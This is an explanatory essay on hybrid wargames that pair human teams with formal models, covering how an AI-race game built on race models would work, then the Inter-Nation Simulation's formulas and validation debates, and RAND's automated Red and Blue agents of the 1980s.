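# Games that combine human teams with formal models of the AI race

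## What a hybrid game is and what a race model computes

In a hybrid game, people choose strategy and a quantitative model computes some or all of the results. The people usually play in teams, each representing a country, a company or a military command, and they decide again after the model computes the results of their last decisions. Political scientists, nuclear strategists, climate educators and navies have all built hybrid games, some as early as the late 1950s. The race between companies and states to develop advanced AI would suit a hybrid game because economists and AI researchers have already written race models. These are formal models of actors who compete to develop AI first and can usually go faster by taking less care.

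A hybrid game combines a wargame with a simulation. Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* defines a wargame as any representation of conflict or competition in which people make decisions and have to respond to the consequences, so it need not involve war. If a program makes all the decisions, the result is computer analysis, not a wargame. In a Cold War example from 1961, several organisations, including the CIA, asked the strategist Thomas Schelling to run classified games for them. A Red team and a Blue team submitted plans, and a control team then updated the scenario. Decades later, the political scientist Reid Pauly studied the archives of such games and found that senior officials were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even when the control team asked them outright whether they would. *War Gaming Research Forum* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) reports on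 the Naval War College forum where he described this work.

A simulation can run without any people in it. John Lawson, a contractor for the US Marine Corps' modelling office, defines the terms in a deliberately loose way in a 2016 journal issue from CSIAC, a US defence information centre. He calls a computer model an algorithm that represents something, and a simulation one or more models showing behaviour over time. The equations that Frederick Lanchester devised during the First World War are a simple example, because nobody makes any decisions once the starting values are set. In their best-known form, each army loses strength at a rate proportional to the size of the other. If 1,000 soldiers fight 800, and each disables a twentieth of an enemy soldier per hour, the larger army loses 40 soldiers in the first hour and the smaller one loses 50. The second hour starts with 960 against 750.

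One small hybrid is BrainSTORM, which Charles Starkey of the firm Group W presented at the forum that Burns and colleagues recorded. It uses STORM, a simulation of whole military campaigns, as the engine of a point-and-click wargame. Players give the orders, and the simulation computes what happens when ground, air and naval forces meet.

### One turn of play

Suppose that two teams play a leading AI power and a follower six months behind it. Their game needs a core model, the equations or program that turn the teams' choices into the next state of the game. They could use the model that Gan (2026) built in *Agreements Have a Clock* to study how long two countries could keep up an agreement to pause AI development. It already runs in a browser on a companion web page, but a visitor who runs it alone has only a simulation with a control panel. It would become a hybrid game once two teams worked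 the controls and each had to deal with the consequences of the other's choices.

At the start of the turn, each team divides its stock of compute (chips, data centres and the electricity to run them) among serving customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. More compute for one use leaves less for the others. Both teams submit their orders before either sees the other's.

Someone then has to turn the orders into model inputs, because people do not naturally speak in shares of compute. For example, the leading team may write only that it wants a serious push on safety. A member of the game staff then decides that this means raising the safety share from 5 percent, the baseline in Gan, to 20 percent, and taking the extra compute from customers. The equations leave out the team's reasons and anything it informally promised the other side. Designers can avoid this translation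 by having the teams fill in the numbers themselves, but then the teams can take only the actions that the form includes.

The core model then updates the state. In Gan's baseline, compute doubles every six months whatever anyone does, so a six-month turn leaves each team with twice the chips. Capability rises with the compute used for research, and rises faster as the models improve. Quadrupling the safety share makes safety learning only one and a half times as fast, because half of the ordinary learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns. Over six months at Gan's learning rate, this reduces the danger attached to a given capability and pace to about 46 percent of its starting value, compared with about 60 percent if the team had left its safety share unchanged. At the end of the update, the program draws a random number to determine whether a catastrophe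 has happened.

The white cell, the neutral people who run the game and rule on moves, reviews the core model's output before the teams see it. A ruling that replaces or adds to that output is an override. Charles Turnitsa of the Georgia Tech Research Institute, in an article on adjudication in the same CSIAC issue, sketches a system in which referees may accept, modify or ignore each computed result. Overrides matter most when a team tries something the equations don't cover. For example, Gan's model has no term for the follower sabotaging the leader's data centres, so the white cell might rule that the leader loses a fifth of its compute and enter the new figure. The model then calculates from a number that a person made up, and by the end of a run (one complete play of the game) it can be hard to tell how much of the final position came from the model and how much from the white cell.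 A good log helps analysts trace this afterwards. SWIFT, a Pentagon toolkit for turn-based wargames that Ellerbe, Selke and Ottenberg describe for CSIAC, tracks the changes that each action and ruling causes.

The turn ends with a report to the teams, which need not be complete or accurate. In SWIFT, the controllers can limit what each side perceives. A designer might likewise let the follower see the AI systems that the leader has released but not those it is still testing, or add random error to an intelligence estimate. These choices can affect how the race unfolds. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a race between two firms and finds that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when a firm's internal capabilities stay hidden until deployment, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

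### Rules, judgement and the computer

Adjudication is deciding what happens as a result of the players' moves. Turnitsa calls it rigid when the game system's rules determine the result, as in most board games, and free when referees decide from their own expertise. Rigid adjudication is fast if the inputs arrive quickly, and it treats every team alike, but it can't handle moves the designers did not foresee. Free adjudication can handle any move, but it takes longer and is subject to the referees' biases. Semi-rigid adjudication lets referees use a formal system without being bound by it. Most hybrid games with an active white cell are semi-rigid, a category that includes both white cells that only glance at a spreadsheet before deciding and those that almost never change the model's output.

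Fixed rules can also differ in how they treat chance. A naval game may use the expected result instead of rolling dice, so that a gun firing 100 rounds, each with a one-in-four chance of hitting, scores 25 hits. This works badly for an AI catastrophe, which either happens or doesn't. Gan gives the example of a 1 percent monthly hazard, which adds up to a probability of about 11 percent over a year. Designers either draw a random number and let some runs end early, or announce the probability and continue the game. The outcome of a single run can't show whether 11 percent was the right figure.

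A computer can serve three roles in a game. The simplest is bookkeeping, which means storing orders, moving pieces on a map and hiding each side's information from the others. A game that uses a computer only for bookkeeping is still an ordinary wargame. Ellerbe and colleagues state explicitly that SWIFT, which fills this role, is not itself a model or a simulation.

A game is hybrid when the machine's role is to compute outcomes, which can range from looking up a result in a table to simulating a campaign. The operational-analysis site opanalytics.ca compares elaborate combat software to the rule books of rigid wargames, except that players see an interface while the complexity is hidden in algorithms and data. This makes the software harder for players to argue with than a rule book.

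The computer can also play a side. In a one-sided game at the U.S. Naval War College, a control group plays the opposition from a script against a single cell of players, and a program can take the control group's place. Peter Perla, whose definition of a wargame many professionals use, revised it in 2007 to require decisions by "a human player or players", as quoted by the Naval Postgraduate School, so one person playing against a machine is enough. Turnitsa prefers live opponents for games meant to discover something, because they resist a plan most strongly. A program that plays a side also needs rules for that side's goals and reactions, which are different in kind from a rule for how fast capability grows.

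### What a race model contains

Race models descend from economists' models of patent races, in which firms spend on research and the winner takes the prize. Fudenberg and Koh add a disaster that harms everyone, and the danger of such a disaster is the usual reason for modelling an AI race. Their model has two profit-seeking firms, while Gan's has two countries, a leader and a follower. The 2016 model of Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman allows any number of competitors. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out that model and builds on it.

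Not every race model includes compute. It drives everything in Gan's model, but Fudenberg and Koh give each firm only a speed between zero and one, so a game built on their equations would have to add its own account of where the chips come from. Capability is what the actors accumulate. Fudenberg and Koh define it as the sum of past speeds. In Gan's model, capability speeds up research, which for the same compute runs ten times as fast at the end of the modelled period as at the start, and some capability leaks to the follower.

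Race models represent safety effort in very different ways. In the Armstrong model, each competitor picks a level of safety between zero and one. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), each team decides in every round whether to follow the safety precautions, which is slower and takes more resources, or ignore them. Countries in Gan's model use compute to improve safety and keep the knowledge they gain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a safety threshold advances at a steady rate that firms cannot change, and each firm chooses only whether to run ahead of it.

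The accident function gives the probability of disaster based on capability, safety effort or both. In the Armstrong model, the winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. In the model with rounds, the risk grows with the number of times the winner skipped precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on how far the most capable firm is above the safety threshold. Gan's model separates the danger of using a powerful system from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties are still unknown, and safety knowledge reduces both.

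The choice among these models would change a game considerably. If both teams announced a pause, the danger from training would stop at once under Gan's rule, while the danger from existing systems would continue but decline as safety research went on. Under Fudenberg and Koh's rule, systems already above the threshold would stay dangerous until the threshold rose to their level, however much the teams wanted to spend on safety. The Armstrong model cannot represent a pause, because each competitor sets its safety level and the danger comes when the race is over.

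Payoffs represent what each actor stands to gain or lose. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), the winner of a safe race receives 1, the losers receive nothing, and every player takes a loss if there is a disaster. The Armstrong model adds enmity, a number for how bad an actor considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

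### Assumed equations and behavioural predictions

A race model contains assumed equations and behavioural predictions. The assumed equations are rules of the core model that the designers supply, such as a growth rule or an accident function, and playing a hybrid game does not test them. The behavioural predictions are derived from the formal model and describe what the actors will choose, so human choices in the game can contradict them.

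Fudenberg and Koh assume how capability accumulates, how fast the safety threshold moves, how danger rises above that threshold and what the firms earn, and from these they derive how the firms behave. When the danger is low, both firms racing is an equilibrium (neither gains by changing its behaviour alone), but restraint is not. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, and when the danger is high only restraint is. Two teams playing the low-danger case may still hold back, which would count against the prediction. Almost any result would fit the prediction in the intermediate case. The teams' conduct can't show in any of the three cases that danger actually rises with distance above a threshold, because the computer applies that rule whatever they do.

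Gan's paper has two layers that a designer could separate. The lower layer models how compute, capability, safety knowledge and danger grow. The upper layer is a game between the two governments, which Gan solves, concluding that in one example a voluntary agreement to pause can hold until about month 19. A hybrid game would keep the lower layer as its core model and replace the solution with human players, who would decide for themselves how long to keep the agreement. If they broke it in month 6, that would be evidence about the upper layer only.

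Fitting an equation to a number can make it look better supported than it is. Gan marks in a table which inputs are assumptions and which are fitted, and says that the figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan fits the scale of the danger to a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, but the 75 percent is itself a judgement from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) simply assumes that a winner that raced has a 0.85 probability of avoiding catastrophe. Combat modellers have similar trouble. Turnitsa calls the factors in Lanchester's equations extremely difficult to get right, even though there are many historical battles to study.

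The designers assume the payoffs, as they do the model's other equations, but payoffs describe what people want, and players have their own goals. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find restraint easier if they cared about losses to society as well as to themselves. If a team holds back when the theory predicts it will race, the prediction may be wrong, or the team may not have been playing for profit. When a program plays one side, its behaviour is also an assumed rule, so nothing that side does can count as evidence against the theory.

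The dispute over hybrid games is about the effects of this division. One view is that the games test models, because people who have to act inside a model expose wrong predictions about behaviour and moves that its builders forgot. The rival view is that they make untested models more credible, because people who have lived through the results come away trusting the equations that produced them. Guidance from Allied Command Transformation gives some support to each view. It states that wargames "are not validation tools by themselves" but can be a valuable part of validation, and that simulations can add "significant realism and trust" to a game. In their essay on why wargaming works, Perla and McGrady write that, when it does, it can appear "almost magical in its power to inform and instruct". That power does not obviously depend on whether the model's accident function is right.

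## The Inter-Nation Simulation: human teams and equations from the late 1950s

The Inter-Nation Simulation, or INS, was one of the earliest hybrid games. Harold Guetzkow and his colleagues at Northwestern University began developing it in the late 1950s. People played the leaders of simulated nations, and fixed formulas computed the effects of their decisions on each nation's economy, armed strength and politics. Guetzkow had training in mind from the start, and asked in *A use of simulation in the study of inter-nation relations* (1959) whether heads of state and foreign ministers could learn from simulations as generals do from war games. Coplin reports in *Inter-Nation Simulation and Contemporary Theories of International Relations* that the game spread to a number of American universities. Its users also spent years comparing its results with historical data, so it is a good case for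 asking how much such comparisons can establish.

### What the formulas computed

Teachers and researchers kept changing the INS for their own purposes, so there was never a single version. Bremer's doctoral thesis, *National and International Systems* (1970), sets out the basic formulas with their usual constants.

Each turn, the leaders divide their nation's basic capability, a single number for all its productive resources, among three uses. They can produce consumer goods, add to basic capability, or build force capability, which covers forces for use at home and abroad. Each use has its own conversion rate. At a rate of 1.4, for example, 100 units of basic capability yield 140 units of consumer goods. The population uses up the consumer goods within the turn, while both kinds of capability carry over and depreciate. In Bremer's version, basic capability loses 2, 5 or 10 percent a turn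 and force capability loses 20, 30 or 40 percent, with the rate chosen at random.

The leaders depend on the support of the validators, the INS name for the population outside the ruling elite. The validators want consumer goods and national security, and the formulas score both. Let P be the amount of consumer goods the nation could make if it made nothing else, and C the amount the leaders actually supply. The minimum the validators will endure, M, depends on P:

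M = P × (1 − P/380,000)

Consumption score = 1 + 55 × (C/M − 1) − 41 × (P/M) × (C/M − 1)²

The score is 1 when the leaders supply only the minimum. Each extra unit raises it by less than the one before, and this levelling off is more pronounced in rich nations.

Security score = 3 × (strength of the nation's alliance ÷ strength of all other nations) + 1.3

A nation's strength here is its force capability, leaving out whatever the leaders reserve for internal control, plus half its basic capability. Overall satisfaction, S, is the average of the two scores. It feeds into the leaders' chance of staying in office, together with decision latitude, L, which measures how far the leaders can ignore the validators. The constants suit a scale from 1, where the leaders depend on the validators completely, to 10:

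Chance of staying in office = 0.01 × (11 − L) × S + 0.1 × (L − 1)

A hypothetical nation has 76,000 units of basic capability, 20,000 of force capability and conversion rates of 1 throughout. Its minimum is 60,800 units of consumer goods, so it must commit four-fifths of its economy to consumption before its leaders make any choices. Its alliance exactly matches the strength of everyone else, which gives a security score of 4.3, and the draws produce depreciation of 5 percent for basic capability and 30 percent for force capability. The table compares a cautious allocation with one that moves a twentieth of the economy from investment to consumption.

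| | 85% consumption, 10% investment, 5% force | 90% consumption, 5% investment, 5% force |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods supplied | 64,600 | 68,400 |
| Consumption score | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| Overall satisfaction | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| Basic capability next turn | 79,800 | 76,000 |
| Force capability next turn | 17,800 | 17,800 |
| Chance of staying in office, L = 1 | 43% | 57% |
| Chance of staying in office, L = 10 | 94% | 96% |

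The second allocation gives up all of the nation's growth. It raises political safety by 14 percentage points for leaders who answer fully to the validators, but by only about 1.5 points for leaders who can ignore them. Both allocations let the armed forces shrink, but under the first the validators would hardly notice. If the leaders reserve no forces for internal control, the nation's strength in the security formula falls only from 58,000 to 57,700, because economic growth makes up for most of the lost weapons.

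Leaders who let satisfaction fall below a threshold also risk a revolution. Its probability depends on decision latitude and on the share of the forces they hold back for internal control. A revolution destroys those forces and a fifth of basic capability. In this example, that fifth is 15,200 units, or two turns' investment at the cautious rate. The new government gets a satisfaction bonus of 2 points in the next turn and 1 in the turn after.

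The players made all the allocations and also handled trade, aid, alliances and diplomacy. This division makes it easy to tell whether some findings come from the formulas or the players. If accountable governments in the INS lost office more often when consumption fell, that would only reflect the office formula. How much growth the players were willing to give up to stay in office would be a finding about the players.

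Bremer's thesis gives an example of this second kind. The original game let leaders try to increase their own decision latitude. The reward was large: in the example above, moving from 1 to 2 raises the chance of staying in office from 43 to 48 percent. But Bremer found in the data from past runs that participants had seldom used the option, and he dropped it from his own version. Perhaps the attempt required giving up too much under the original rules, or perhaps people who play politicians for a few hours care less about keeping power than real politicians do.

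### Brody's nuclear experiment

Researchers also used the INS to study events they could not study any other way. In *Some systemic effects of the spread of nuclear weapons technology*, Brody (1963) used it to study a future with many nuclear powers. His hypotheses concerned alliances, threat and hostility. For example, he expected that nations would see more threat in the opposing bloc than in their own, and that the hostility a nation perceived would correlate with the hostility it expressed.

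The political scientist Dina Zinnes later reused his data. Her article, *A Comparison of Hostile Behavior of Decision-Makers in Simulate and Historical Data* (Zinnes, 1966), describes a set of runs with seven nations. She compares 18 pairs of nations within a bloc with 24 pairs across blocs. These totals count each pair in both directions, so they correspond to one bloc of four nations and one of three.

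The security formula matters to any experiment about alliances. Suppose the nation in the worked example belongs to an alliance with a total strength of 150,000, facing an equally strong rival bloc. If its leaders leave the alliance, their nation's strength of 58,000 is set against 242,000, and their security score drops from 4.3 to 2.0. Under the cautious allocation, fully accountable leaders' chance of staying in office would fall from 43 to 31 percent. A team that left its alliance would therefore be acting against the incentive in the equations, and the designers could fairly attribute the decision to the players.

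Perceived threat is harder to attribute to either the players or the formula. If nuclear weapons count as force capability, a nation that acquires them lowers the security score of every nation outside its alliance before any player has reacted. An increase of 30,000 in the rival bloc's strength would take the score in the example from 4.3 to 3.8. The players write their own messages about feeling threatened, but the game penalises them for outsiders' strength. A finding that teams saw more threat in the other bloc than in their own therefore reflects both the players and the formula, and the runs alone can't separate the two.

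One way to get around this is to look for the same pattern where no formula was involved. Zinnes tested Brody's hypotheses and some others on diplomatic documents from the six weeks before the First World War. The record is unusually full because the new governments of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia had published their predecessors' papers to discredit the old regimes, and Britain and France later felt compelled to publish most of theirs. The 1914 documents supported almost every hypothesis about expressed hostility that the simulation data had supported.

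The apparent evidence that the players behaved like governments depends on how hostility is measured. The simulation data used an index built from three themes in the players' messages, while the 1914 data used simple counts of hostile statements. When Zinnes measured the simulation with counts as well, most of the support disappeared. The counts even had small negative correlations with the index built from them, which she could not explain. The psychologist Dean Pruitt also pointed out to her that the hypotheses were not independent. If nations both see and express more hostility across blocs, perceived and expressed hostility will automatically be correlated, so several matches may amount to only one. Zinnes called her results suggestive and noted that 1914 was a single crisis, and perhaps an unusual one because it ended in war.

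### Replaying 1914 with students

In *An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I* (1967), Charles and Margaret Hermann describe two pilot runs at Northwestern in the summer of 1961, part of a research project for the US Navy. The Hermanns represented five of the nations involved in the crisis and set the values in the formulas for each. The players were students, who received a history of international affairs, statements of their nation's policy, a sketch of the person they were to play, and disguised versions of real diplomatic messages from 1914.

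The casting was meant to address the most obvious weakness of student players. The Hermanns chose historical figures for their influence on events and for the amount of material about them. For France they included Philippe Berthelot, an official with no authority to commit his government, because he was in effect running the foreign ministry while the president and premier were away in Russia. They then identified each figure's personality traits from written sources and used them to choose students for the roles. They admitted that this method was rough, since they had only a small sample of writing for each figure and did not check whether two readers would find the same traits in it. Even students whose temperaments matched perfectly would have lacked the experience of office, and they had no armies or careers at stake.

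Another problem was that players might recognise the game as 1914. A player who did would know that war had followed, and might steer towards it to match history or away from it to avoid a catastrophe. Many participants reported a similarity to the First World War on a questionnaire afterwards. Hermann and Hermann thought this was partly due to the question, which offered a list of historical events to tick and did not ask when the player had noticed the likeness. There was also some evidence that a messenger had suggested the parallel to several players near the end of one run.

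Leaving out Serbia, where the crisis began, may also matter. One of the Hermanns' statistical comparisons used 1914 data on the five nations in their simulation. When Zinnes ran a similar test with Serbia included, the result was no longer significant.

The Hermanns anticipated much of this criticism. They wrote that two runs could only illustrate what a larger programme might do, and that they had examined a way of evaluating simulations more than they had validated the INS. They were unsure whether to publish the study, and did so partly because other writers were already discussing it.

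More runs would have helped, but even an accurate simulation might not reproduce the war if the war was unlikely. Thorson (1974), in *The Inter-Nation Simulation Project*, a review of the project's methods, asks what follows if the true probability of the events leading to the war was only 0.3. Sidney Verba had raised the same worry a decade earlier. With a probability of 0.3, a perfectly faithful simulation would produce those events in both of two runs only 9 percent of the time, and in neither run 49 percent of the time. A simulation that reliably reproduced the war would then overstate its probability. Nobody can check the true probability directly, because 1914 happened only once.

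### Guetzkow's comparisons and the critics

In 1968 Guetzkow published a long survey of correspondences between simulations and what he called "realities". As Thorson recounts, he looked for partial likeness rather than a one-to-one match, because every simulation simplifies what it represents. The likeness was sometimes in the outputs, such as a pattern of alliances, and sometimes in the processes that led to them, such as decision-making inside a foreign ministry. He acknowledged that researchers could judge the processes less often, because there was too little suitable research.

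This gap weakens the whole programme, because similar outputs can come from different causes. Real governments might arm because they fear their neighbours, while students might arm because the security formula rewards it. A comparison of arms spending would still show a match. Thorson argues that a simulation used for policy advice should reproduce the internal changes as well as the final results, and the main validation studies had looked only at results. He adds that many of the project's own papers said the INS was not well enough established to rely on heavily in making policy.

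*Reliability and Validity of Some Patterns of International Interaction* (1969) compared the correlations in one series of INS runs with those in another, and only 2 of 21 differed by 0.20 or more. The patterns were therefore fairly stable from one group of players to the next. This stability also does not show whether they came from something general in how people handle international politics or from the formulas, since both would produce stable patterns.

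One of the two main replies Guetzkow's colleagues gave to such doubts was that validity depends on purpose. In a 1967 essay that Thorson discusses, Charles Hermann argued that a simulation may be good enough for one use and strikingly unsatisfactory for another, and that including people changes what testing its validity involves. This is a fair defence of using the INS to generate hypotheses, but a weaker defence of using it in the classroom, where students were learning how international politics works from formulas that nobody had confirmed. The few teaching studies that Thorson had seen did not find the game clearly better than methods such as case studies.

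The other reply was that the INS was unfinished and its builders knew it. Bremer quotes the researcher John Raser, who compared this kind of simulation to a skeleton that further research would slowly flesh out. Raser contrasted the INS with TEMPER, a computer model of world politics from the defence company Raytheon. In his view, TEMPER's weaknesses were likely to become permanent because the people in charge of it had to justify it by immediate use in policy, while the INS stayed with researchers who could keep improving it. By his argument, the danger lies more in how an institution uses a model than in the model's equations.

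*Global Models*, a later review of a volume in Guetzkow's honour, objects from the opposite direction. It criticises the habit of treating reality as constant and changing the model to fit it. The review uses war games to show that people inside a model act on intentions and respond to one another, and it calls for simulations that involve a much wider range of people. This approach might improve discussions, but it is hard to see what would then count as evidence against a model.

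### Taking the players out

Bremer removed the human players from the INS to see how the results would change. He kept most of the formulas and wrote rules for the decisions players had made, including allocation, trade, aid and diplomatic conflict. In his program, SIPER, simulated nations predict each other's behaviour from the past. A nation can assume that a rival will repeat its last action or that the rival's latest change will continue, or it can use an average or a trend line. It can also switch to whichever rule would have worked best last time.

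Bremer ran 24 simulated systems of five nations each and compared them with data on real countries. He looked at how three attributes of a nation were related to fourteen kinds of behaviour. SIPER matched the real data in about two-thirds of these relationships, while the INS, with people making the decisions, matched it in just under half.

On this measure, human players made the game less realistic. The students may have been poor substitutes for governments, which have large staffs and long-standing policies and may behave more like a fixed rule than a handful of people do in an afternoon. But besides removing the players, Bremer changed some of the formulas and chose the decision rules himself, so the improvement may be partly due to his skill as a modeller. His experiment is still the best evidence on the student problem, because both versions were compared with the same real-world data.

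It also raises a doubt about the attempt to replay 1914. When Bremer treated one turn as a year, his simulated nations changed much faster than Western countries had in recent years. The fit improved when he treated a turn as a decade, and he concluded that the model was better suited to long trends than to short-term changes. Those results are for SIPER, but SIPER and the INS share the same economic core. The July crisis lasted about six weeks, so equations for growth and depreciation could have contributed little that was realistic. Almost everything of interest in the Hermanns' two runs must have come from the students and the documents they were given.

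## The RAND Strategy Assessment Center: models in the players' seats

Bremer replaced the INS players with rules to study the simulation itself. Ten years later the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that works largely for the US military, replaced players with programs so it could rerun the same simulated war with one thing changed. Its RAND Strategy Assessment Center (RSAC) began work in April 1980 on a game of conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union. A program could play any side, people could take over from it, and a military model computed the results.

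The project grew out of dissatisfaction with both human wargames and analytic models. Shukiar (1985), in *Automated War Gaming*, traces it to a 1978 review by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. Wargames with human teams took in politics, allies and the fear of escalation, but different teams responded differently to the same scenario. Analysts also couldn't find out what a team would have done from another starting point, because the team had already played the game. They could change one number in an analytic model and run it again, but these models often amounted to missile duels or comparisons of weapon counts. Paul Davis, the centre's director, and Winnefeld add in *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center* (1983) that modellers tended to include what they could calculate and leave out leadership, morale and surprise.

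In 1979 the Pentagon asked for a method that combined human judgement with computer models, in a request that Davis and Winnefeld reprint. It ruled out a gaming facility whose outcomes depended on players' decisions "in some unrepeatable way". RAND decided to write experts' judgement into programs. It could instead have tried to make human games more systematic by having players record their reasons, then replaying the game after telling one team to reverse a close decision. Davis and Winnefeld thought this impractical because human games take a long time, players lose interest after a few repetitions and dislike heavy constraints, and a standing group of experts is expensive.

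### Programs for countries and armies

The Red Agent played the Soviet Union and the Blue Agent the United States. A simpler program, the Scenario Agent, played every other country. The Force Agent, the game's core model, tracked military forces worldwide and computed the results of combat. Red and Blue took turns, usually for 10 to 30 moves in all.

The Scenario Agent determined whether a country would grant bases to a superpower, ask for its help or join the fighting. The analyst could assign the country a pattern of behaviour, such as that of "reluctant allies", who delay unless they see their own interests at stake. RAND did not try to model how a government reached its decision.

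The two superpower programs had the same structure but different rules and data. Experts disagreed about how Soviet leaders would behave, so RAND wrote several versions of the Soviet program, called Ivans, and several of the American one, called Sams. RAND defined each Ivan's character with nine descriptors, including his willingness to take risks and his opinion of the adversary's will. Ivan 1 was adventurous and contemptuous of the United States, while Ivan 2 was more cautious. If the United States put its forces on worldwide alert, Ivan 1 might see this as a timid, minimal response and press on, whereas Ivan 2 might be alarmed and change his plans. The descriptors gave the rule-writers a common picture of each character, from which they still had to write detailed rules. *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986)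 describes this step as moving from an imprecise "image" of decision-making to a precise program.

Expert judgement also entered the core model. Davis and Williams (1982), in *Improving the Military Content of Strategy Analysis using Automated War Games*, preferred scripting a battle's result in advance to using a combat model with little credibility. For example, they could postulate a surprise Soviet breakthrough in Europe, without modelling how it happened, and study whether NATO could contain it. This was a sensible way to handle events that nobody could simulate, but readers of the results needed to know which battles the Force Agent had computed and which the staff had scripted.

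### From an expert's rule to an order

Specialists wrote the rules by working through a possible campaign with maps, intelligence estimates and computer-assisted games between human teams, looking for the points where each side would have to choose. In Davis and Winnefeld's simplest illustration, Red may invade a country quickly or slowly, Blue may respond with conventional forces, and whoever loses may escalate to nuclear war. Real campaigns had far too many branches to draw, so the team turned its sketches into general rules. The resulting "analytic war plan" covered a whole war and included branches for what the enemy might do.

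The 1982 version of the system compared the current situation with a library of situations analysts had already studied, and carried out the instructions attached to the closest match. By 1985 RAND had designed a programming language, ABEL, so that specialists in military affairs or the Soviet Union could read, criticise and change the rules. *Knowledge engineering for Rand Strategy Assessment Center military command level models* (Schwabe, 1985) describes the military rules as largely statements that people could read and a computer could execute.

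Shukiar prints a simplified excerpt from a plan for Soviet forces in the western theatre of Europe. It orders the forces to deploy and then pauses. If they finish deploying, the plan goes on to its next step. If the time limit passes first, it requests an extension from the level above. If events have made the plan unsuitable, it reports the problem and waits. A specialist who thought a Soviet commander would attack before his forces were ready could find the line that makes the plan wait for deployment and rewrite it.

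A decision to attack in Europe would start at the Red Agent's national level, which represented the Soviet leadership. This level would review the state of the war in each theatre, set a limit on escalation, revise its objectives if necessary and select a set of plans. It would then run the game forward twice, once with the old plans and once with the new ones, to compare the forecasts. These runs used Red's own assumptions about Blue, which might be wrong, because the system barred each side from reading the other's data.

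The plans then went to a global level, which mobilised forces and assigned them to theatres, and to a European level, which coordinated three theatre commands. The command for the western theatre issued the deployment order, which changed each unit's target position. The Force Agent moved the units towards these positions as it advanced the game clock. At every tick the system checked whether any rule called for a new decision, and stopped the clock if one did. If Blue then used tactical nuclear weapons, a theatre plan for conventional war would no longer apply, so the theatre command would report to the level above it, and the question might go back to the national level.

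In 1985 parts of this chain were still only a design. According to Shukiar, the global and European levels did little more than pass control up and down. RAND had also not yet written the rules that would let an agent misperceive its opponent or learn from the opponent's behaviour, though Davis and Winnefeld considered such misperceptions crucial to understanding how wars escalate.

### People in the programs' seats

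A human team could replace the Red or Blue Agent, or let the program propose each move and overrule it when necessary. One team could play against the program, or several could play one another while the system handled most of a control team's tasks. RAND also experimented with having human teams play some smaller countries.

The human players had less freedom than in an ordinary wargame. In the 1985 version, a team that replaced the national level chose among the war plans already in the system, though it could adjust their settings and test them with trial runs. Shukiar advised against letting the team give orders directly to the Force Agent, because an order to use nuclear weapons, for example, would contradict a conventional plan that was still running. A team could show that the programmers had misjudged which plan people would pick, but it was much less likely to introduce a plan they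 had missed unless someone stopped the game to write new rules. The early system also had no convenient way to record why a human team had acted, though anyone could trace how a program had reached its decision.

The main benefit of automation was that analysts could change one thing at a time. In 1982 RAND ran a baseline war that began with a Soviet move into Iran, followed by four variants. One gave the United States a different force posture, one used a different Blue Agent, and two changed how other countries behaved. Davis and Winnefeld's chart of the five runs shows endings ranging from a partition of Iran to a nuclear exchange between the superpowers. With the different force posture, Red abandoned its plan because the American rapid deployment force arrived so quickly. In one of the variants where other countries behaved differently, Blue sent tactical aircraft to Turkey, and Red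 then planned to strike Turkey as well.

Because programs played these five games, the analysts could trace the difference in outcomes to the change they had made in the force posture. With human teams, they could not have told whether the posture or the players caused it. But they learned only that a fast American deployment stopped this particular Red Agent, whose rules made it respond to fast deployments. The runs gave no evidence of whether Soviet leaders would have responded the same way. Davis and Winnefeld drew no conclusions about strategy from so few runs with such crude assumptions.

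### The developers' verdict

The 1982 system needed four or five operators and a supervising analyst. One full cycle of moves took up to 20 minutes, and a typical game of ten moves took about half a working day. This was quick for a wargame but slow for the studies RAND had in mind. Davis and Winnefeld estimated how many values of each variable a Pentagon study might want to try:

| Variable | Minimum | Preferred |
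|---|---|---|
| Starting scenario | 1 | 4 or more |
| Soviet behaviour (Ivans) | 2 | 4 |
| US behaviour (Sams) | 2 | 4 |
| Allied behaviour | 2 | 8 |
| Behaviour of states in the region | 4 | 8 |
| Force capabilities | 3 | 100 |
| Battle outcomes | 20 | 100 |
| Weather, accidents and so on | 3 | 10 |
| Total combinations | 5,760 | about 410 million |

They hoped that the next version could play two to four games a day. Even the minimum study would then take at least 1,440 working days, or nearly six years. They expected to cut the number of runs to a third by replaying only the part of a game that changed and by working out some results without a run. Random sampling might cut the number by a further factor of three to ten. If both savings worked, 192 to 640 runs would remain, which would take about 50 to 320 working days.

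The minimum study has twenty values for battle outcomes but only two for Soviet behaviour. Davis and Winnefeld suspected that a few well-chosen Ivans would cover a wide range of circumstances, but admitted they could not yet prove it. This guess mattered a great deal because the project founders' main complaint had been that American analysts misunderstood how the Soviet Union thought.

The choice of Ivans also affected how the results looked. Davis and Winnefeld proposed charts showing the share of runs that ended in deterrence, a regional war or a nuclear war. They warned that there was no reason to expect these charts to predict anything and that data to test them would probably never exist. Still, they considered the charts essential for showing how results changed with the assumptions, which is the purpose of exploratory modelling. A reader may mistake a share of runs for a probability.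 If an analyst added a second aggressive Ivan, the share ending in war would probably rise, even though nobody had learned anything new about the Soviet Union.

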